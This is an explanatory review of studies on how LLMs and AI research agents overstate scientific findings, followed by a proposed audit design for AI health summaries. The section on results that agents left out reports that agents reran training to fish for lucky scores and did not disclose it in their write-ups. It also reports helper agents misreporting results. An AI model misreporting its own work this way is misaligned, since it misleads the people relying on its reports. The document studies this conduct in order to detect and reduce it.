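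The table gives the results for 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which already contained a generalized conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee began with the four older models in January 2024 and tested the newer ones in March 2025. The first prompt only asked for a summary, the second told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Request for accuracy |
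|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |

Nearly every model generalized more often than the scientists had. Peters and Chin-Yee write that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a generalized conclusion, but 39 is an odds ratio. With a plain request, 89% of its summaries contained a generalized conclusion, compared with 20% of the abstracts, so the summaries were about 4.5 times as likely to contain one.

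They also recommend Claude for summarizing science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they treat a nonsignificant difference as no difference. The odds ratio was about 2.3 (95% interval 0.95 to 5.4), and the model's overgeneralization rate was 40%, close to the 41% for ChatGPT-4.5, which they list among the models that overgeneralize.

The tendency to broaden claims is clearer when each summary is compared with its own abstract. Claude 3.7 Sonnet introduced a generalization in 22 cases and removed a generalization in two. If both were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also tended to broaden claims, but less strongly, with 14 generalizations introduced and three removed.

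Newer models were generally worse. The rate rose from Claude 2 to 3.5 and 3.7, from LLaMA 2 to 3.3, and from GPT-3.5 Turbo to ChatGPT-4o, then fell with ChatGPT-4.5. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that the people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones, so models learn to leave out qualifications. The set-up may also explain part of the change, since they used most of the newer models through public chat websites, whose settings they could not control.

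### Temperature, accuracy prompts and human writers

One such setting is temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0, the least random setting, than at 0.7 (95% interval roughly 50% to 88%). Only 400 of the summaries were written at 0, and chat websites often don't let users change the setting.

Asking for accuracy seemed to backfire, raising the odds of a generalized conclusion across the models by a factor of 1.90 (interval 1.11 to 3.26). The effect varied greatly between models. DeepSeek's rate almost doubled, LLaMA 3.3's was already close to the maximum, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell.

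Peters and Chin-Yee cautiously compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to. A simpler possible explanation is that the accuracy prompt may have led to longer summaries. One generalized sentence was enough to classify a whole summary as generalized, so longer summaries would have given the models more chances to generalize. Measuring the share of sentences that contain a generalization would help separate the two explanations.

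Peters and Chin-Yee also compared LLM summaries with those that medical experts had written of the 100 full articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (interval 3.06 to 7.70). In their abstract, they call this "nearly five times more likely", again treating odds as probabilities.

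The experts also set a high standard for comparison. Their summaries did not generalize significantly more than the articles did, whereas press officers often strengthen scientists' claims. The result shows that these three LLMs were less careful than specialists writing for doctors, but not that they were less careful than a typical press office.

### When a broad phrase is acceptable

Patients want to know whether a treatment works for people outside the study, so one objection is that a summary has to generalize to be useful. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements can be justified, but argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get claims with the same scope as the original's.

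Their measure depends heavily on tense. In all eight comparisons where they break down the older models' results, exactly as many summaries became generalized as moved from past to present tense. New recommendations were much rarer, appearing in at most 5% of summaries. A change of tense can be trivial, as when DeepSeek turned "was associated with" into "is associated with" in a summary about weight-loss surgery and cancer.

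Other changes are serious. One abstract reported that two specified doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes but did not affect their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" and left out the doses, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index.

In another case, researchers found that each additional favourable factor, such as a healthy habit, "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes in women who had had diabetes during pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but on the Cardiff scale it would also count as a change from correlation to unconditional cause.

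In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) studied how people interpret such phrases. They showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely it applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to use it or read more. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both released in 2025, answered the same questions 50 times each.

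Putting a generic claim into the past tense lowered readers' ratings of its scope by an average of 0.36 points on a five-point scale. This effect is small, and the published figures imply a drop of only about a quarter of a point for laypeople. Readers also found past-tense claims slightly more credible than generics, so a careful summary need not be less convincing.

Differences between readers were about as large. After adjustment for wording, laypeople rated the conclusions' scope 0.32 points higher than psychologists did and 0.49 points higher than biomedical researchers did. ChatGPT-5 rated it 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated it 0.53 points higher. A scientist might therefore approve a generic claim in a summary without realizing how broadly patients will interpret it. An LLM used to check the summary might be even less likely to object.

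Participants also chose the wording they thought best for reporting a significant, medium-sized effect. Of the human participants, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", 16% chose the past tense and 6% chose the plain generic, which leaves out "This study suggests". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its answers, often because it was direct and easy to use, while DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly chose "suggests", as people did.

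This result partly supports the objection. In the 2025 audit, Peters and Chin-Yee counted LLaMA 3.3's statement that "the study suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" as an overgeneralization, although most people later preferred this form. Their rates therefore include some wording that many scientists would accept. The plain generic is harder to defend, because few people chose it and readers took it to apply more widely.

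The dependence on tense also affects one proposed remedy, which is for developers to make models report results in the past tense. That would lower the measured rate almost automatically, but a model could still write that a drug "was safe and effective for young people" and leave out the dose, the duration and the unfavourable result.

### Results from newer models and other tasks

All ten models in the 2025 audit have newer successors, so the rates in the table don't necessarily apply to current models. The few results from later models come from somewhat different tasks.

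*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared LLMs' and experts' answers to questions about papers on microbes and cancer. Neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, invented or distorted anything in its 75 answers. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did in two answers, and GPT-5 Nano did in seven. Even for a model with no such errors in 75 answers, the true error rate could be as high as about 4%.

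That is encouraging, but answering a specific question about a paper leaves less room for broad conclusions than summarizing it does. All four models also left out something the experts had included in most of their answers. Omissions matter more in a summary, where leaving out a dose or time limit can make a narrow finding seem general.

Jang, Lee and Choi (2026), in *SciZoom*, used Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, to list the contributions of machine-learning papers. Two people checked 223 of these statements against the papers and on average rated 92% fully supported, 8% partly supported and none unsupported. However, about a third of the lists contained at least one statement that was only partly supported. The coders attributed these faults to imprecise numbers. Their agreement was moderate (kappa 0.50), which shows how hard it is to tell full from partial support.

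The University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License* reports that LLM summaries frequently removed hedges, strengthened causal claims or used more confident language than the original studies. It also found that causal wording in abstracts made readers more likely to believe that a finding was causal, though the effect was smaller when the study design was clearly labelled. Stating the design in a summary might therefore make readers less likely to be misled by overconfident wording.

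### Fewer hedges in published abstracts

Papers themselves could also lose hedges if researchers use LLMs to write or edit their abstracts. Jang and colleagues compared 44,946 machine-learning papers submitted before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words of abstract, a drop of 23%. Assertive words such as "prove" and "demonstrate" hardly changed.

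The drop is small in absolute terms. An average abstract has 177 words, so hedges fell from about one per three abstracts before ChatGPT to one per four after it. Jang and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with LLMs removing expressions of doubt. They argue that a change in scientific culture would have increased assertive language as well as reducing hedges.

But they did not identify which abstracts an LLM had helped to write, and hedging may already have been falling. Thelwall cites a count of hedges in 2,652 articles from the journal Science, where they became less common between 1997 and 2021. A better test would compare researchers' drafts with the versions an LLM returned.

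### Whether readers notice

Readers would be better protected if they could recognize LLM-written text and treat it with more caution. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 69 people who knew machine learning could recognize it. Most of them had a doctorate or were working towards one. The study used three abstracts for each of 150 papers: the original, a version edited by Llama 3.1 8B (a small model from 2024), and one the model wrote from the rest of the paper.

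About half of the participants had to guess which kind of abstract they were reading. They were right in 35 of 98 cases (36%), close to the 33% expected by chance. Of the 33 abstracts written entirely by the LLM, they identified three correctly and thought 20 were written entirely by humans. Some participants treated numbers as a sign of a human author, and others mistook clumsy human writing for an LLM's.

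Readers who did not know the source trusted all three kinds of abstract to a similar degree. On a scale from −2 to +2, the averages were 0.51 for LLM-written abstracts, 0.38 for human ones and 0.28 for edited ones. When the researchers disclosed the source, the averages were 0.54 for LLM-written abstracts, 0.78 for human ones and 0.83 for edited ones. Disclosure did not reduce trust in the LLM-written abstracts, but trust in the other two kinds rose more.

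The researchers did not check whether the abstracts were accurate, so the study can't show whether readers trusted inaccurate ones. But if specialists can't recognize an LLM's abstract, they are unlikely to read it more carefully unless someone tells them an LLM wrote it.

### Press releases written with LLMs

Companies already use LLMs to write press releases. *AI wrote nearly a quarter of corporate press releases in 2024* (2025) describes a study in the journal Patterns that also found AI writing in an average of 17% of the corporate and governmental texts it examined. These figures don't measure whether the releases exaggerate, and corporate announcements differ from university releases about research.

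Press releases can also shape LLMs through training. In *LLMs as Science Journalists*, Alshomary, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, based on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to interview researchers and help them explain their work to the public. They started with about 41,000 papers and their press releases. An LLM selected releases that used accessible language and discussed the research's context and importance to society, leaving 18,000 for training. They also generated imaginary interviews from each release and the opening of its paper.

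The researchers treated the releases as models of good communication and did not select them for how well they matched the papers. In the Cardiff samples, between a fifth and a third of the releases about observational studies exaggerated causal claims. If the training releases were similar, the imaginary interviews could contain similar exaggerations, presented as the scientists' own answers.

The risk is less direct than with a model that writes releases, because the trained models only ask questions and the researcher writes the summary. Most of the doctoral students who tried the system preferred it to a general-purpose LLM, partly because it prompted them to explain their work's importance to society. Such questions could help a researcher explain a finding clearly or encourage them to promise too much. Coding the students' summaries against their papers, as the Cardiff group did with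 press releases, would show which happens.

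## Audits of longer research reports written by AI agents

An AI agent is an LLM that can use tools, such as a search engine or a computer that runs code, over many steps. People ask these agents for long reports on what is known about a question, with dozens of citations. Overstatement is harder to find in these reports than in a summary of one paper, because a report's conclusion may not appear in any single source.

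Suppose an agent writes that the hypothetical migraine tablet "prevents migraine" and cites three trials. Two small trials found fewer attacks among women with severe migraine, and a larger one, in men and women, found no clear difference. All three papers exist and are about the tablet, and two of them support the claim. An auditor who only looked up the citations would probably accept the claim, although the three trials together support a much weaker one.

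Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this fault "smoothing". A smoothed claim is a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence. Some of them support it, but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows.

### How SmoothScore works

Singha Roy and colleagues built SmoothScore, a five-step chain of LLM prompts, to measure smoothing. One example comes from a report on two ways of building image generators, in which the agent concluded that a method based on "image tokens" appeared more promising than one based on Stable Diffusion.

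1. An LLM extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, and keeps every hedge and limit in the original wording.
2. For each conclusion, one LLM searches the full text of every cited document for supporting evidence. Another searches the same documents for evidence that contradicts or limits the conclusion.
3. An LLM lists the topics on which the documents bear on the conclusion, called aspects, and merges those that overlap.
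4. It assigns each piece of evidence to an aspect, so that findings on the same point stand side by side. In the example, human raters preferred the images of Emu3, a token-based model, to those of a Stable Diffusion model, but a table in the same Emu3 paper gives Emu3 the lower score on another test.
5. GPT-5 scores the conclusion from 1 to 5 by asking how much it would have to change to match the evidence.

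| Score | Smallest change that would make the claim faithful to the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Change its scope, certainty or comparison, but keep its main direction |
| 4 | Narrow it substantially or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace it |

The judge has to consider the claim's wording, because one sound counterexample disproves "X always works" but a few failures do not disprove "X can work". It also has to weigh the evidence by relevance instead of counting items. For a single prediction about how developers will train AI models, the searches produced 61 supporting items and 77 opposing ones, but many of the 77 did not contradict the prediction.

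Like the Cardiff coders, SmoothScore takes the sources as given, so a conclusion can score 1 even if it repeats the sources' spin or the agent left out an important study with conflicting findings. SciConBench avoids the second problem by comparing agents' conclusions with experts' conclusions on the same questions. The best agent in its first round reached an F1 of only 0.337 for factual content, but a low F1 can result from omissions as well as from false or overstated claims.

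### Seven systems, four sets of questions

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on 125 questions, more than half of them about AI research, from four existing collections. Four of the systems were general models with web search: GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic. The other three were Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial research agent, and DR Tulu and QUEST, which are smaller, openly available agents. The table shows the share of claims that scored 3 or more, except in the last column, which combines the four collections and counts only scores of 4 and 5.

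| System | ResearcherBench (65 questions) | ScholarQA-CS2 (25) | DeepResearch Bench II (18) | ResearchRubrics (17) | Score of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 32% | 23% | 23% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51% | 45% | 52% | 54% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 46% | 54% | 58% | 6% |
| QUEST | 55% | 64% | 68% | 73% | 16% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 68% | 59% | 62% | 9% |
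| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 90% | 85% | 92% | 33% |

Even the best systems overstated about a quarter of their main conclusions. Scores of 5 were rare, so the overstated conclusions were usually defensible but left out an important qualification.

The number of sources explains little of the smoothing by itself. Gemini Deep Research cited the most documents, 31 to 49 per report on average, and so had the most evidence to reconcile, but QUEST did poorly with only about ten per report. Within each system, reports with more citations did not have noticeably more smoothing.

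Agents repeatedly extended a result from one setting to all settings, as also happens in summaries of single papers. They also repeatedly made partial solutions sound final, for example by claiming that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem that it only reduces.

The remaining pattern can arise only when a writer combines sources. One report recommended three ways of speeding up a model and claimed that together they would keep it fast at any size. Each had worked separately in particular settings, but none of the cited papers had tested them together.

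Singha Roy and colleagues noticed smoothing more often when the agent was asked which of two approaches was more promising, because it then dropped qualifications to justify a choice.

### Checking the scores against people

Two members of the team scored 73 claims with the same rubric, without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score to 58% of the claims and were within one point on 96%. GPT-5 agreed with one of them almost as often, giving the same score on 56% and coming within one point on 93%.

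Agreement was weaker on which claims were seriously overstated. This person gave a score of 3 or more to 62% of the claims that GPT-5 scored that high, so by the person's standard 38% of GPT-5's flags were false alarms. GPT-5's scores also differed more between systems than the person's did. GPT-5's averages were 1.71 for Luna, 2.60 for DR Tulu and 3.04 for Gemini, while the person's were 1.96, 2.16 and 2.71. The gap between the best and worst systems was 1.33 points in GPT-5's scores and 0.75 in the person's.

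The ranking of the three systems is more reliable than their exact scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the same ranking as GPT-5 when used as judges, with Google's agent last. This makes it less likely that the ranking reflects bias by GPT-5 towards the two best systems, which also come from OpenAI. Gemini and Claude both gave higher scores overall than GPT-5, which is another reason not to treat the percentages in the table as exact.

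The human scores covered only the last step. To test the evidence search, the team had Luna and Sonnet 5 revise their reports using the collected evidence. On a separate marking scheme written by experts, Luna's score rose by 4.4 points and Sonnet 5's by 12.0, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 when they revised without new material. The search had evidently found relevant information, but the revised reports were two to three times as long as the originals, and a longer report has more chances to satisfy a marking scheme.

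### Agents that do not read what they cite

On the ResearcherBench questions, Luna opened only 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%). For the rest, it relied on search extracts with a median length of 585 characters (roughly 90 words), which leave little room for a study's limitations. Sonnet 5 opened 34 of the 1,458 documents it cited (2%). SmoothScore read every document in full in both of its searches, so the auditor had usually read far more than the writer.

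Singha Roy and colleagues then had both models write new reports under different conditions. Some conditions gave the model the full text of the documents it had cited, and some included a prompt instruction to match the strength of its claims to the evidence. The table shows the share of claims that scored 3 or more.

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29% | 61% |
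| Instructions added | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents supplied | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

Together, the two measures more than halved the problem. In the audit of single-paper summaries, asking the model to avoid inaccuracies seemed to increase overgeneralization, so the wording of such instructions may matter as well as the material the model is given.

The models don't seem to have lowered their scores by hedging until their claims meant nothing. The new reports were longer and contained only about a tenth fewer main conclusions. The original version of one report, by Sonnet 5 or Luna, advised protecting a model's existing knowledge during further training in a "soft and probabilistic" way, never by freezing it permanently. The new version still recommended protecting it but listed freezing as one of several ways to do so, in line with the cited papers.

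### Numbers from the wrong experiment

Some agents run experiments and write papers about them, so there is no earlier publication to check the text against. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes a test of such agents, called Into the Unknown, by Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories. Nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers, and only 21 of the 135 resulting papers passed an integrity check.

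*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that the agents had invented their results. The LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, rarely found hard-coded results or borrowed code (1% of checks each). Far more often, the paper did not match the code (52%) or its numbers did not match the recorded results (38%). One paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320.

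Alfaqeeh's team then traced numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of the 211 that reported results, 158 came from the experiment the paper described and 53 did not. But 47 of those 53 appeared in the agent's files, attached to a different run, measure or model. After weighting to represent all the numbers in these papers, the share was 81%. One paper gave 1.57 as the factor by which a method increased the number of quantum operations, but in the files 1.57 was the time in seconds that one step took.

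A search for the number alone therefore misses most of these errors. In the team's samples, it accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Their own program also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels on each matching entry in the files:

score = words in common / √(distinct words in the two together × words around the number)

The program then repeats the calculation for ten slightly different numbers. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The program certifies a number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of all ten alternatives. For example, it certified an entropy of 0.8749 bits because an entry labelled as the entropy in bits contained 0.87487 (score 0.38). It rejected a result of 0.1000 that matched 24 entries, because the closest was a configuration setting (score 0.11).

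Of the 85 numbers the program certified, 78 were correctly attributed (92%, interval 84% to 97%). But in the sample set aside for the final test, 19 of the 31 uncertified numbers were also correct, so a lack of certification is a reason to check further, not evidence of an error. Given the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 95% of the correct numbers but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

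The result of 21 passes out of 135 also depends on the judge. When the team re-graded 30 of the papers with Opus 5.5 in a somewhat different set-up, 12 passed, compared with 6 originally. In the original grading, GPT-6 Astra checked only two or three points about numbers in each paper. Papers by Opus 5.5 did nearly as well on those points as papers by GPT-5.6 Sol, but the program could certify only 14% of all the numbers in Opus 5.5's papers, compared with 63% in Sol's. Opus 5.5 may have reported its headline numbers correctly and been less careful with the rest, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues regard this as a hypothesis.

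### Results that agents left out

A paper can also mislead when every number in it is correct. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each to invent a better way of training a language model. Their techniques were compared with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's achieved 15% of that method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's did not improve performance.

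Both write-ups overstated their results. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and reported scores that benefited from luck. If a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. A paper that gives only this best score will seem to show an improvement.

The records show that both models recognized the problem. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up did not mention repeats. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or drew on existing work. Owen and Bye do not consider the write-ups directly untrue, and they leave open whether the models cheated deliberately or were confused.

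Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found nearly the opposite behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' human authors reviewed the agents' work and rejected it in both cases. But when Kirgis's team read the logs and code, they found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with claims that would have been easier to promote, and dropped them as evidence against them emerged. In one project, the agent ran a fairer comparison with a rival method, which overturned its own main claim.

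Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught each case before the final draft.

The difference doesn't seem to come only from the model. In a repeat of one project, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had left out its reruns in Epoch AI's experiment, registered its hypotheses and reported a negative result. Epoch AI had asked for a higher score than a known baseline, so an agent could benefit from lucky runs, while Kirgis and colleagues had asked for a paper good enough for a leading conference. The different instructions are a plausible explanation, but the evidence is a handful of runs that also differed in other ways.

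Negative results can be overstated too. One agent tested a few signals for detecting when a model's data had changed, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap". Auditors whose codebook covers only exaggerated benefits would miss this mistake.

### Logs and data as the reference text

An auditor who had only the Epoch AI write-ups could not have discovered how often the agents had repeated their runs. Comparing the abstract with the rest of the paper would not have helped, because both would leave this out. The auditor needs the logs, the code and the results files.

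People who check clinical trials face a similar problem. Suppose the migraine trial's paper had presented better sleep as the primary outcome throughout. The abstract would agree with the paper, and only the trial's public registration, which names migraine days, would reveal the switch. This is why some of the coders and programs described earlier look up the registered outcome.

Researchers register a trial before they know the results, so the registry entry shows what they planned to test but not how many analyses they later tried. An agent's log can show every attempt, but unless a plan was written in advance, it may be unclear which attempt was the real test and which were preparation. The judge in Into the Unknown used both kinds of record and found that papers departed from the method stated beforehand in 27% of the checks for this.

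Logs can also be incomplete, because agents do not always save the values they calculate, and the files can be enormous. Alfaqeeh's program ran out of time on 15 of the 135 submissions, and another 16 were too large for the team's storage. LLMs may be able to do more of the reading. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the best automated checker of policy research found 99% of errors in a test with single errors, up from about 30% for the best models 18 months earlier. The 99% figure does not measure false alarms.

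Even complete records can't show that an experiment was a good test of the question. One of Kirgis's agents supplied a script that reproduced every result in its paper, so an auditor could have traced all the numbers. But the expert reviewers rejected the work because the agents had relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data that could not support their conclusions.

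## Designing an audit of AI summaries with these methods

Suppose a health website uses an LLM to turn new studies into two- or three-sentence summaries for patients. Its owners want to know how often the summaries overstate a finding, whether the overstatement comes from the model or the papers, and how to reduce it. The audit below is a proposal, not an established procedure. It combines methods from research on spin and exaggeration with newer ones for testing LLMs. Figures without a named source are invented for the example or calculated from stated assumptions.

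### Two checks for every claim

The Cardiff group compared press releases with papers, and Boutron's group compared abstracts with trial results. Auditors of AI summaries should make both comparisons, because together they show where an overstatement entered.

| | Results support the claim | Results do not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| No stronger than the source | Accurate | Inherited spin |
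| Stronger than the source | Exaggeration without spin | Added spin |

If the source already overstates a result and the summary goes further, the coder records both inherited and added spin.

The source is whatever text the service gave the model. Thelwall found that authors in many fields state their main result most cautiously in the discussion section. If the model received only the abstract and its summary lacks a caveat from the discussion, auditors can blame the website's owners, who didn't supply the full paper, but not the model. If the model received the full paper, auditors can use the Cardiff rule and count a claim as exaggerated only if it goes beyond the strongest statement in the paper.

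For the second check, someone who understands the statistics writes a one-page sheet for each paper, listing the study design, the people studied, the primary outcome with its confidence interval, and the harms. For a trial, the primary outcome should come from the public registration in case the authors changed it later. The Cardiff coders avoided this work, which is probably the most labor-intensive part of the audit, by taking each paper's claims as given. The sheet should be finished before anyone reads a summary, so that the summary's wording can't influence it.

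### A short codebook

The coders answer five questions about each summary.

| Item | What the coder records | What counts as overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Causal strength | The strongest claim about each relationship: none, "associated with" or "might", "can", or a direct cause | A higher level than the source uses or the design supports |
| Population | The people, dose and duration, stated or implied | A wider group or longer period than in the source or the study |
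| Primary outcome | Whether the summary gives the result, and how | Leaving out a nonsignificant result in favour of a better one, or presenting it as a benefit or as proof of equivalence |
| Caveats | Which of the source's main caveats remain | Nothing by itself, but the coder counts the losses |
| Advice | None, implicit, explicit to professionals, or explicit to the reader | More direct advice than the source gives or the results justify |

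The causal levels come from the Cardiff group's seven-point scale, with levels merged where readers can't tell them apart. The Cardiff coders graded only the opening of a news story, but a coder should grade all of a three-sentence summary.

The population question covers the same changes as the audit by Peters and Chin-Yee, except that a change from past to present tense doesn't count by itself. Coders can record tense separately to keep the results comparable with that audit. To avoid the Cardiff replication's problem with advice, coders should not count sensible warnings or a change from "doctors should consider" to "ask your doctor".

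Coders should also note errors in the other direction, such as "the treatment does not work" after an inconclusive trial. They should count the claims in each summary, since a longer summary has more chances to contain an error. Before the audit starts, they should try the codebook on about 20 papers outside the sample and rewrite any rule they apply differently from one another.

### One finding, two summaries

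In an invented study, researchers randomly assign 240 women aged 60 to 75 who sleep badly to 12 weeks of evening walks or to their usual routine. The primary outcome is sleep time, measured with a wrist monitor. The walkers sleep 8 minutes longer per night, with a 95% confidence interval from −6 to 22 minutes. They also rate their sleep as significantly better, but they know which group they are in. Among the walkers, blood pressure is lower in women who walk more often.

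The abstract describes the participants but leaves out the primary result. It ends, "Evening walking improved sleep quality and is a promising option for older women who sleep badly. More frequent walking was associated with lower blood pressure." The service gives the model only this abstract and produces two summaries on different days:

- Summary A: "Evening walks improved sleep quality in women aged 60 to 75 and are a promising option for those who sleep badly. Women who walked more often tended to have lower blood pressure."
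- Summary B: "An evening walk helps older people sleep better and lowers their blood pressure. If you have trouble sleeping, try walking after dinner."

| Item | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Causal strength | Accurate | Added spin: "lowers" turns an association into a cause |
| Population | Accurate | Added spin: "older people" includes men |
| Primary outcome | Inherited spin: no mention of sleep time | Inherited spin: no mention of sleep time |
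| Caveats | None in the abstract to lose | None in the abstract to lose |
| Advice | Inherited spin: "promising option" | Added spin: direct advice to the reader |

Auditors who compared the summaries only with the abstract would approve Summary A. If they compared them only with the results, they would reject both summaries without learning that the two need different remedies. A more faithful model would correct three of the four faults in Summary B but neither of the faults in Summary A, because those faults came from the abstract.

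How the coder classifies Summary A also depends on what the service gave the model. If the model had received the full paper, including the result for sleep time, the coder would classify leaving out that result as added spin.

### Sampling papers

The auditors should draw papers at random from those the service summarizes. They also need enough trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes, the kind Boutron's group studied. They can sample more of these trials and then weight the results so that the final rate still applies to all the service's papers.

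For example, suppose null trials make up 20% of the service's papers but half of the sample. If the summaries overstate 50% of the null trials and 25% of the other studies, the unweighted rate is 37.5%. The rate for the service as a whole is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 25%, or 30%.

Recent papers are better for an audit than old ones, because the model may have seen old papers and their published summaries in training. *Not too long do read* (2025), a test of very short LLM summaries of scientific papers, found that models had memorized some of their training examples and that their summaries varied extremely in length.

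### How many summaries

A press office issues one release per paper, but an LLM can write a different summary each time. The auditors should therefore generate several summaries of each paper, using the same settings as the website. Setting the temperature to 0 would make the output more predictable, but it could change the rate being measured, as the audit by Peters and Chin-Yee suggests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

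If every summary were independent, the number needed to estimate a rate of 30% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would be:

n = 1.96² × 0.30 × 0.70 / 0.05² ≈ 323

Specifying percentage points is important because some formulas and programs use relative error instead, as Stevenson (2021) warns in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*. A relative error of 5% would be only 1.5 points here and would require about 3,600 summaries.

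Ten summaries of one paper are not independent, just as ten cows from one herd are not. Stevenson gives the standard adjustment, called the design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

Here b is the number of summaries per paper, and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on summaries of the same paper, which is 1 if those verdicts are always the same and 0 if they are no more alike than verdicts on different papers. With ten summaries per paper and a correlation of 0.3, D is 3.7, so the auditors need about 1,200 summaries from 120 papers. The table applies the formula to other numbers of summaries per paper.

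| Summaries per paper | Design effect | Summaries needed (approx.) | Papers needed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 323 | 323 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 520 | 173 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 710 | 142 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 1,200 | 120 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 2,160 | 108 |

The auditors need at least about 97 papers (0.3 × 323), however many summaries they generate, because extra summaries average out the model's random choices but not the differences between papers. If each paper takes two hours to prepare and each summary takes five minutes to code, the audit would take the least time with five or ten summaries per paper, about 340 hours, compared with about 670 hours with one summary per paper.

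The auditors should check the assumed correlation of 0.3 in a pilot. Weighting for the extra null trials will usually widen the margin of error further.

Ignoring the grouping can make a result look far more precise than it is. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The generalised estimating equations that the Cardiff group used would also account for the grouping. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for analysing tests of language models, includes calculations for repeated answers to the same question.

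Repeated runs also show how much a single run could mislead. Peters and Chin-Yee had ChatGPT-4 summarize the same 100 medical articles three times. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.8, 4.5 and 9.0 times as high in the summaries as in the articles. Across all the models they retested on abstracts, the differences between rounds were not significant, so the jump in the third round may be due to chance. But an audit with only that round would have reported an effect about twice as large as in either of the others.

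### Human coding

Two people should independently code about 300 of the 1,200 summaries, taking two or three from each paper. The Cardiff group double coded a similar share in 2014.

The coders should not know which model or prompt produced a summary. Adams and colleagues and Singha Roy and colleagues took similar precautions. Headings, bullet points and recurring phrases can reveal a system even when its name is hidden, so the auditors should at least remove the formatting. They could also include summaries by human writers, both for comparison and to keep coders from assuming that every text came from an LLM.

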